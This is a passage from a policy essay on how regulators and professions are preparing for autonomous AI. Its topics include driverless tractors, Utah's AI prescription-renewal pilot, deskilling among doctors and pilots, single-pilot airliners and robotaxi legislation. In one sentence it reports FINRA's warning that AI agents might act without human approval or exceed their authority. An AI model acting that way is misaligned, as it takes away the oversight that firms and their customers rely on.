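Cal/OSHA inspectors can immediately forbid the use of a dangerous machine, but only if they are on site. The agency received 111 new positions in July 2026, 84 for enforcement, after the state cut $16 million from the previous year's enforcement budget. None of the positions went to the Standards Board, the separate body that writes the tractor rule. In Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, Michael Miiller, who represents winegrape growers, warns that requiring approval for each machine could overwhelm Cal/OSHA with hundreds of applications from dozens of companies. The growers want lighter rules, but the vacancy figures support his warning.

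| | FDA | NHTSA | Bank of England and FCA | California's Standards Board and Cal/OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to admit and limit | Strong for devices, little over exempt advice software | Weak, except where a vehicle needs an exemption | Strong for authorized firms, weak for their AI suppliers | Strong where employees are present |
| Staff | Down nearly 15% from 2023 to 2025 | Down 25% from 2025 to 2026 | AI is a supervisory priority for 2026 | About 20% of district office posts vacant |
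| Records and tools | Manufacturers' files, Elsa | Compulsory crash reports | Firms' records, a survey every two years | Paper case files |
| Pause within hours | Yes, for a dangerous device | No general power, usually a recall after an investigation | Yes, for an authorized firm | Yes, if an inspector is present |
| Money | Congress and fees from industry | $1.72 billion in 2025, $1.29 billion requested for 2027, mostly for state grants | Levies on financial firms | Cut in 2025–26, new posts in 2026–27 |
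| Split of duties | States license the professionals | States permit the service | The Treasury must designate suppliers | The board writes rules, Cal/OSHA enforces them |
| Outside criticism | Developers find its review unclear and slow | No comprehensive plan for automated vehicles | "Wait and see" | Hiring plan only partly in place |

### What readiness rankings leave out

Published rankings measure little of this. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranked the United States first of 188 countries in its 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI, which scores factors such as national strategies, the technology sector and data. Within months NHTSA was dismissing its automation specialists, a change that such an index cannot measure. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, also from 2024, includes regulation but scores whole economies. KPMG's 2020 index of readiness for autonomous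 vehicles was more relevant because it rated 30 countries partly on policy and legislation.

In 2022 Mhairi Aitken and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute reported on interviews with staff at British regulators and found wide differences in their readiness for AI. Interviews can reveal missing skills that a national score doesn't show, but staff may not know whether an emergency power works until they need it. An auditor could test this in a day by staging a fault and timing how long the regulator takes to get the logs and issue an order.

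### The "wait-and-see" dispute in Britain

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It told the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed around AI. It also told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, a power the Treasury had held for more than a year without using. Designation would let financial regulators oversee these companies directly.

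Breeden (2026) rejected the charge on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was analyzing scenarios of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core markets, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests for the financial sector, and simulating herding among trading agents. Its Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, although the risk could grow quickly.

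This is more than waiting, but less than the committee asked for. In a stress test, firms have to show how they would cope with a particular crisis, whereas the scenario analysis in Breeden's letter mainly guides the Bank's own thinking and may shape later tests. The Bank and the FCA also survey firms' use of AI only every two years, which is infrequent for a risk that could grow quickly. A bank that deployed agents a month after answering might not report them for almost two years, unless its supervisors asked.

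Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but criticised the Treasury, whose powers over suppliers were "sitting unused". In April the Treasury said it expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026, but it would not name the companies under consideration. The gap Hillier identified is the more serious one, because the Bank can order one lender to stop using a faulty model, but if forty lenders rent the same model, the fault is at a company the Bank does not supervise.

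Ministers, however, had asked the Bank for a plan to enable AI innovation and for annual reports on how its regulation had helped innovation and growth, according to the reply from Breeden and Woods (2026). A regulator that has to report its contribution to growth every year should also report the failures it caught.

### What sandboxes have taught

The FCA opened the first widely copied regulatory sandbox in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 for financial technology in 57 countries. Sandboxes have helped regulators understand new products and companies understand the rules. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms in its first group that finished testing were moving toward a wider launch. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. These results show that the scheme was good for the companies, but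 not whether their customers did better.

Sandbox operators tend to count the companies they admit rather than the rules they rewrite, so it is harder to say how often a trial changes a permanent rule. One example is Japan, which let companies test electric scooters on university campuses in 2019 and, after further trials on public roads, changed its traffic law in 2023 so that people aged 16 and over could ride them without a license. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, within months of its AI office's first agreement with a company developing one, but the law probably owed more to the office's own study of the subject than to the trial, which had barely begun.

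Monarch's tractor trial did not lead the Standards Board to change its rule. The board had told its staff to monitor the trial and ask for updates, but it had not said what result would make it reconsider the rule. Utah's prescribing pilots also still operate under temporary waivers. A sandbox is more likely to produce a lasting rule if the regulator commits in advance to a date by which it will either change the rule or end the exemption.

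Sandboxes also carry a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The applicant chooses which rule it wants lifted, knows the system better than the officials do and usually supplies the results. California's board, for example, had only the results that Monarch supplied. The officials who invited the company in also want the pilot to succeed.

The people who might be hurt in a trial are often left out of designing it. When the board rejected Monarch's petition in 2022, its chair, David Thomas, complained that "you have to have representative workers involved in this at some point", Agri-Pulse reported. Including them would make a trial slower to arrange, but a favorable result would be harder to dismiss. Regulators should also publish the applications they refuse and the trials they end early, because if a sandbox has neither, they are probably not checking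 very much.

### Federal law and state rules

In the United States, states hold many of the powers on the checklist, but the Trump administration wants a single national approach to AI. Congress has resisted a blanket ban on state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that covered decisions about loans and healthcare. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so unless Congress acts, the task force has to persuade judges to block these laws.

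In transport, federal law already stops states from setting their own standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. Once NHTSA finishes its driving test for software, states could lose the right to demand a stricter one, though they would probably still decide who may run a taxi service. Congress is considering bills that could change how power is divided between states and the federal government, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) called the path to a comprehensive framework uncertain.

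Federal approval of medical software could limit patients' right to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety. Patients in Utah can now sue over an AI prescription, but they might lose part of that right if the FDA approved the software by that route. A broad federal ban on state AI rules could also threaten the state laws that allow only a doctor to deny an insurance claim.

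A federal ban on state "AI laws" would change farming least. California's 1977 rule on driverless tractors doesn't mention AI, so the ban might not cover it, and federal safety law has no rule on driverless tractors to replace it.

Supporters of a national rule say that companies cannot build to fifty different standards. This argument is persuasive for the design of a car, and more so for a truck that crosses three states in a day. It is much less persuasive for the power to suspend a service, because a state agency can act on a local danger without waiting for the federal regulator. Overriding state rules would also give more work to a federal agency that has just lost a quarter of its staff. Congress should therefore strengthen that agency before it removes state regulators' powers.

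### Rules first, or supervised use

Regulators and the groups that lobby them disagree about whether to write rules before a system works alone or learn from supervised use first. Worker advocates in California want better data and clear safeguards before driverless tractors run near people. Miiller proposes an interim period in which machines built to international standards could work while the state collects its own data. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Society can easily change a technology early on, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

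One argument for writing rules first is that permission is hard to withdraw. A city that lets in 1,000 driverless taxis soon has passengers who rely on them and a company that can fight a withdrawal in court. However, a rule written without experience may regulate the wrong thing. California's workplace safety regulators wrote their tractor rule to address rollovers, and it now requires a person on or beside the machine even if it has no seat.

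The choice is less stark than it sounds, because only some of the six items on the checklist depend on experience. A regulator can obtain the power to limit a system, read its logs and pause it before knowing how the system will fail, and will need all three powers when it does. Detailed performance standards can wait, and will be better if they draw on experience. NHTSA has proceeded in nearly the opposite order. Driverless vehicles have already covered hundreds of millions of miles on the road, while the agency has no general power to stop a fleet quickly and its staff is shrinking.

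For tractors, John Shutske and other safety experts have suggested a workable combination of good design standards, black-box recording of near misses, digital boundaries, warnings to workers, and a final performance review for models that will operate near people. California could grant Miiller's interim period on those terms, as long as Cal/OSHA had someone who could interpret the recordings.

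## Preparing the professions

People who work beside an autonomous system take over whatever it cannot handle, so the preparation they need depends on which tasks those are.

| Occupation | What still reaches the person | What that person needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Escalated patients, decisions to audit | Time for hard cases, practice without the software |
| Pharmacists | Prescriptions no doctor has seen | A label showing that software decided, and a doctor to call |
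| Pilots | Sudden failures of the automation | Regular hand-flying and surprise drills |
| Drivers | Stranded vehicles, requests for remote help | Retraining, and a limit on vehicles per person |
| Traders | Runaway orders | Authority to stop the system, and rehearsals |
| Loan officers | Customers contesting a refusal | The model's real reasons, and power to reverse it |
| Farm workers | A heavy machine moving nearby | A stop control within reach, and no penalty for using it |

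Few of these needs are technical. European data protection guidance, for example, requires anyone who reviews an automated refusal to have the authority and competence to change it. Institutions can find out about such needs before a launch by asking the people concerned, but Utah's AI office did not ask the state's medical board.

### The dispute in Utah

The office and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), and the state announced it on January 6. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. He recalled the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

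Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, explained the pilot to the board in March. On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a new clinical decision, in which the prescriber may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or check for interactions with other drugs. It also wanted medical professionals to review all such proposals before they are implemented, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override that duty.

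The state refused the next day. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was already safe. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that the state had no financial interest in any company. They added that the board was advisory and should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. They invited members to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could help.

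Physician approval addressed the concern about immediate danger but not the board's main objection, because the pilot was designed to end that approval. The earlier medical reviewers were also no substitute for permanent medical oversight. ABC News reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor.

On May 21 the board dealt with the procedural complaint by unanimously ratifying its letter in a public meeting, and it voted to meet the AI office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The June 18 minutes record a long discussion with researchers, the Utah Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the state had begun by asking "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

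Members discussed forming a working group, and Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set one up with the board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for September 17 lists an update from the working group. The group gives doctors a regular way to raise concerns, but the AI office still decides whether to change or cancel a pilot.

### What earlier consultation would have changed

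The changes Utah made after the launch are the best guide to what doctors could have contributed beforehand. The state's slides for the board list outside checks of Doctronic's data, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, clearer terms on liability, and the removal of a drug. The board was not responsible for all of these changes, but practicing doctors could have suggested most of them after reading the draft agreement.

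When Doctronic renews a prescription, the patient's own doctor may never hear about it. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts network. An automatic message would help a doctor who was about to change the drug.

The board meets about every two months, so a discussion between October and the December launch need not have caused much delay. The two sides could also have agreed on what evidence would justify ending prior approval, which they are now arguing about with the pilot under way. In June 2026 the ACP urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair.

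Consultation would not have fully resolved the dispute. The Utah Medical Association told the board that AI should not replace care, and no change to the drug list would address that objection.

### Does using AI weaken doctors' skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics used the AI only on some days.

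The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their unaided rate before its introduction.

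AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose by about three-quarters. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, also suspects that the two groups of patients differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

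A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
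|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The experienced doctors' rate may still have fallen slightly, but probably not by as much as in Poland, though the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

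The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

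Lasting damage to doctors' skills is unproven, but even a temporary decline would matter if the AI failed after doctors had become used to it. A hospital should measure its doctors' unaided performance before it introduces a system, because it cannot get that baseline afterwards.

### The hard case goes to the person with the least practice

Research on pilots suggests which skills fade first. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument.

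In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the easier parts of a job and leave the rest to a person, who needs as much skill as before but gets less practice. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

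Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. Research cited by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. In another specialty, for example, a trainee might need 500 routine cases and normally see them in two years. If software took over nine-tenths of such cases, getting the same experience would take 20 years.

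### Three ways to keep people in practice

As a remedy, experts recommended scheduled work without AI after the Polish study, according to The Decoder. Some evidence from aviation supports this. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. But the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations unaided after AI was introduced, so if AI caused their decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

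Doctors who work without the software can also deprive patients of useful help. They could instead decide first and then see the software's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar methods with 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong advice when using these methods, but they liked the most effective ones least, so a hospital that lets staff choose the method may get the weakest safeguard.

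Simulators let people practice handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. A 2011 review of 609 studies by David Cook and colleagues found that simulation greatly improved health workers' skills and had smaller benefits for patients, though mostly in comparison with no training. Drills should include surprises, because Casner and colleagues found in 2013 that airline pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in their usual training, but much less reliably when the same events came unexpectedly.

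People also need training in when to override a machine. A 20-hour course did not stop the physicians in the Pakistani trial from following bad advice. Seeing the machine make errors may work better. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some trainees see the system give wrong diagnoses. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that it could fail, though still not thoroughly enough.

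The evidence is strongest for simulators, but no single remedy is enough. A clinic could start with a few surprise cases each month and an annual test without the software, then give more practice to anyone whose results decline.

### New duties and who is qualified for them

Doctors who work with autonomous software will spend less time on routine decisions and more on setting protocols, auditing results and treating patients the software refers to them. ABC News reports that Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz expects this to let each doctor manage thousands more patients. But a doctor who sees only unusual cases may lose a sense of what an ordinary patient looks like, so clinics should rotate staff between these duties and normal appointments.

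Auditors need to be able to make the same decisions as the software they are checking, and should not report to the manager whose software it is. The State of Utah's slides suggest another role, supervising a "digital residency" in which software would work under state monitoring after an FDA evaluation. Experienced doctors would have to do much of that supervision and would need to be paid for it.

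People whose jobs disappear will not necessarily get the new ones. Germany's 2022 rules required the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle to have an engineering or similar technical qualification as well as a driving license, which would exclude many taxi drivers.

Farm operators have no licensing body. US safety rules require employers to instruct tractor drivers when they start and at least once a year, but this requirement doesn't cover a lettuce picker working near a driverless tractor. Congress also bars the federal safety agency from enforcing its rules on most farms with ten or fewer employees. Operators learn from dealers, manufacturers and university extension services, which advise farmers. Dealers know the machines best but have a reason to play down the machines' faults.

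Pesticide training is a better model. People who apply the most hazardous products must be certified or work under someone who is, and certified applicators must renew their certification. States could add driverless sprayers to the certification exams and ask extension services to teach the rest of the crew, in the languages they speak, how to stop a machine and report a near miss.

### What professional bodies have adopted

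Most medical guidance still assumes that AI assists a doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a policy with that assumption in 2024, and its representative told Utah's board in June 2026 that the federation had written nothing on autonomous use. Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy stating that only humans can hold a medical license, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

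European endoscopists have gone further on training. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) sets out their society's position that doctors should be competent in standard procedures before they use AI, learn about the biases it can cause, and have their performance monitored throughout. These recommendations come from expert consensus, so nobody yet knows how well the curriculum preserves doctors' skills.

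Pilots' unions have campaigned internationally against reducing airline crews from two pilots to one. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency supported them, concluding that, with current cockpits, leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise could not be shown to be as safe as having two.

In finance, FINRA's December 2025 oversight report warned that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed their authority. It suggested firms track what agents do and consider where a person should be involved. The report created no new rules, and the people who supervise these agents still need no qualification specific to the task.

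### Protecting the public or protecting income

Professions that resist autonomous systems have money at stake. A prescription renewal can require a paid appointment. All 11 people who signed the Utah letter were doctors or physician assistants, and neither of the board's two public members signed it.

There is evidence that professional restrictions can raise prices without improving care. In 2016 Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that children's checkups cost 3 to 16% more in American states that restricted what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor, but found no sign of better health. In 2015 the US Supreme Court recognized that professions have a conflict of interest in regulating themselves, after North Carolina's dental board had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. It ruled that a board controlled by members of the profession is exempt from competition law only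 if the state actively supervises it.

However, people with no medical income to protect share the doctors' concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the Utah board's call for suspension, and both of the board's public members were present when it unanimously ratified its letter. In July, 11 organizations, including Public Citizen, asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to encourage state boards to oppose AI renewals pending further review. The Utah board had asked for a suspension and talks, and had offered to help find safe ways to use AI.

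Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, told Managed Healthcare Executive that automated refills are not especially risky. But if a refill company also sells to insurers, he would ask whether it is mainly trying to help patients or to cut spending on drugs.

Both motives are probably at work, and an objection can be sound even if the person making it would lose money. Asking what evidence would change the objector's mind is more useful than asking about motive. For the ACP, that evidence is independent, peer-reviewed studies that include the problems the software misses. A professional group that would reject the software whatever the results gives the public less reason to trust its objection. Companies should also be asked what evidence would change their minds about the software.

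## Which sectors are likely to hold out longest

Healthcare will probably hold out longest of the four sectors. Within transport, airliners will hold out longer than cars, trucks or trains. Financial firms handed most trading over to computers decades ago, and few people object to a driverless tractor in an empty field. But in every sector, some decisions will be automated early and others may stay with people for a long time.

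### What slows or speeds a grant

The first obstacle is the number of people who can block a system. A trading firm that wants an algorithm to place orders mostly has to convince its own managers. A company that wants software to prescribe drugs has to convince a state AI office and a licensing agency and find physicians willing to attach their names to it, and it also needs the FDA not to intervene. A single board can be enough to stop one, as California's tractor rule shows.

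Visible deaths slow adoption further. Uber suspended its road tests after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and it sold its driverless unit in 2020. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. Deaths from wrongly renewed prescriptions would be scattered and hard to trace, as are deaths among patients who never got a refill, so public alarm is a poor guide to which system does more harm.

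Unclear liability makes firms cautious, and it gives lawyers who represent injured people a reason to oppose new permissions.

Labor shortages give employers more reason to adopt autonomous systems, although workers in short supply also have more power to resist them. The US Department of Labor approved about 385,000 farm jobs for temporary foreign workers in 2024, compared with about 48,000 in 2005, and the Association of American Medical Colleges has projected a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036.

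Cost savings matter most where one person's wages are a large part of the price, as in a taxi ride. Foreign competition matters most for vehicles. In 2025 US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy justified looser rules for driverless cars partly by citing a "race with China". Competition with China has not been an argument for letting AI refill blood-pressure prescriptions in Utah.

The table gives a judgment for each sector.

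| Sector | Likely to go early | Likely to go late | What pushes the early ones | Who can block the late ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Renewing low-risk drugs, clearing plainly normal scans | First treatment of serious illness, refusing care | Too few doctors | Medical boards, legislatures |
| Transport | City taxis, highway freight, metros | Airliners with one pilot, school buses | Wages, rivalry with China | Aviation regulators, unions |
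| Finance | Trading, small purchases within a budget | Refusing credit with no appeal, large household transfers | Speed and volume | Courts, data protection authorities, banks wary of liability |
| Farming | Milking, greenhouse climate, work in empty fields | Heavy machines near crews on foot | Too few workers | Workplace safety boards, unions |

The sorting criteria would predict most of these entries, because the early decisions tend to be reversible or to happen away from people. An exception is Chicago, where Waymo's cars cannot carry passengers without a human driver, even though they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

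### What the public trusts

In an AAA survey published in February 2025, 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and 61% were afraid to ride in one. In healthcare, Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt (2025) found that about 66% of US adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. The Mills Review found that only one in five UK adults would let AI make financial decisions for them. Attitudes are more positive in farming, at least in Germany, where a survey published in 2021 by Johanna Pfeiffer and colleagues found mostly favorable views of digital farm tools, though most of those tools leave the farmer in charge.

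The surveys asked different questions, so their results can't be used to rank the sectors. Low trust also matters less when people can opt out. A robotaxi company can fill its cars with the 13%, although pedestrians can't opt out. An airline that took one pilot out of the cockpit would need nearly everyone on board to accept it.

### Airliners with one pilot

Airlines have reduced cockpit crews before. Many large jets once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and the main American pilots' union fought plans to remove the engineer. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely, and the engineer's seat gradually disappeared, though that still left one pilot to check the other.

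Much of the technology for automating flight further already exists. In 2020 Airbus finished tests in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed using cameras and image recognition. Garmin's Autoland, certified for small aircraft that same year, can choose an airport and land if the pilot cannot. It was first used in a real emergency in Colorado in December 2025.

Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow, for approval of "extended minimum crew operations", a more modest step than a pilotless airliner. Both pilots would take off and land, but during the cruise one could leave to sleep while the other flew alone. Fortune's *Airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two* (2022) reported that an international council of planemakers was also pressing the UN's aviation agency for a roadmap.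 Solo cruising could have begun as early as 2027, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*.

EASA commissioned a study to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The experiments assumed that one pilot would be away for 150 minutes. The main difficulties were these:

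- **Waking up.** Grogginess can impair a pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure barred the woken pilot from taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews found that hard to obey when something had gone wrong.
- **Sudden illness.** In one simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Sensors are not yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
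- **Mistakes.** One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot came back.
- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.
- **The toilet.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, which is less than the planned shift.

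Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for solo cruising. They did not show that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, and one small simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed after an interrupted rest. But the burden of proof was on the applicants, who did not meet it. An American robotaxi company using ordinary cars faces no comparable federal test before launch.

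The study also found that airlines would save little money. Most of their costs would stay the same, and the main possible gain, longer duty periods for each crew, would require a rule change that the researchers saw no sign of. The plan's aim of flying long routes with fewer pilots seems to depend on such a change.

EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology is beneficial with two pilots aboard before it considers removing one. It had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to remain at the research stage for some years. EASA remains open to AI, however, and in September 2026 it was moving toward specific requirements for different uses (Ryan, 2026,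 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

The US Federal Aviation Administration tightened a related rule by ending a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets, a change that affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

Pilots' unions treated the European study as vindication. A survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, also supports their case. Nearly 77% of respondents reported microsleeps in the cockpit during the previous four weeks (Walsh, 2026, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*), though tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. Manufacturers could reply that solo cruising would give crews more chance to sleep, but if the only pilot at the controls fell asleep, nobody else in the cockpit would be awake to notice.

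On December 6, 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the union leader Sara Nelson calls the plan "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The federation says it accepts automation that supports two pilots. EASA's position is similar, so the unions and the regulator will have little to disagree about until someone shows that a machine can check a pilot as well as a colleague does.

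### Organized drivers in Illinois

Drivers have no study like EASA's to rely on, but in some states they have not needed one because the law already requires a human driver. In Illinois, Waymo cannot run its cars without a driver unless the state passes a new law, so opponents only have to block it.

Illinois State Representative Kam Buckner introduced a bill in January 2026 to create a pilot program for automated commercial vehicles. The program would allow them in counties with more than a million residents, which includes only Cook County, and in four other counties, according to IPM Newsroom's *Waymo begins testing in Chicago as bill seeks to legalize autonomous vehicles*. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* that the bill was in the House Rules Committee on November 16, the day before the legislature's fall session opened. Waymo's staff had been driving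 its cars around Chicago since February to map the streets.

The Service Employees International Union estimates that each driverless vehicle replaces about four jobs. That is plausible if a car runs most of the day and replaces part-time drivers, though the union has an interest in a high figure. The union helped pass a law in the spring that lets rideshare drivers in Illinois unionize, so opposition is likely to become better organized. Hoodline's *Waymo robotaxi showdown in Springfield could put Illinois on auto pilot* (2026) reports that the state's trial lawyers also object because they think the legal framework is not ready.

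Voters may agree with them. Teamsters' *Polling Shows Workers and Voters Strongly Oppose Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites a January poll in which nearly two-thirds of Illinois voters opposed allowing any driverless cars or trucks. The figure needs some caution because the union chose to publicize the poll. Shepherd, however, reports that a local transit advocacy group thinks the cars could be useful on Chicago's South and West sides, where trains and buses are scarce, though it wants cities to keep some control.

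Illinois is not unusual. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that driverless bills had stalled in at least eight states by May 2026, and Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* credits the Teamsters with helping to defeat bills in six. Texas, by contrast, let companies start without a special permit. The Teamsters have much less power to get a law passed than to block one.

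Resistance can also backfire. Automatic elevators had existed for decades when a 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators and other building staff kept about 1.5 million people from work. The strike gave building owners a good reason to buy automatic elevators.

### The record of past forecasts

In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 2026.

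Pessimists about automation have also been wrong. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with. Six years later, Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human control.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. In 2025, American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists do more than read images, and someone authorized to sign the report must still do so.

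The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could beat people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist mostly of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Both questions were about what machines could do, so the answers don't predict when people would permit their use.

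### Does faster AI mean faster permission?

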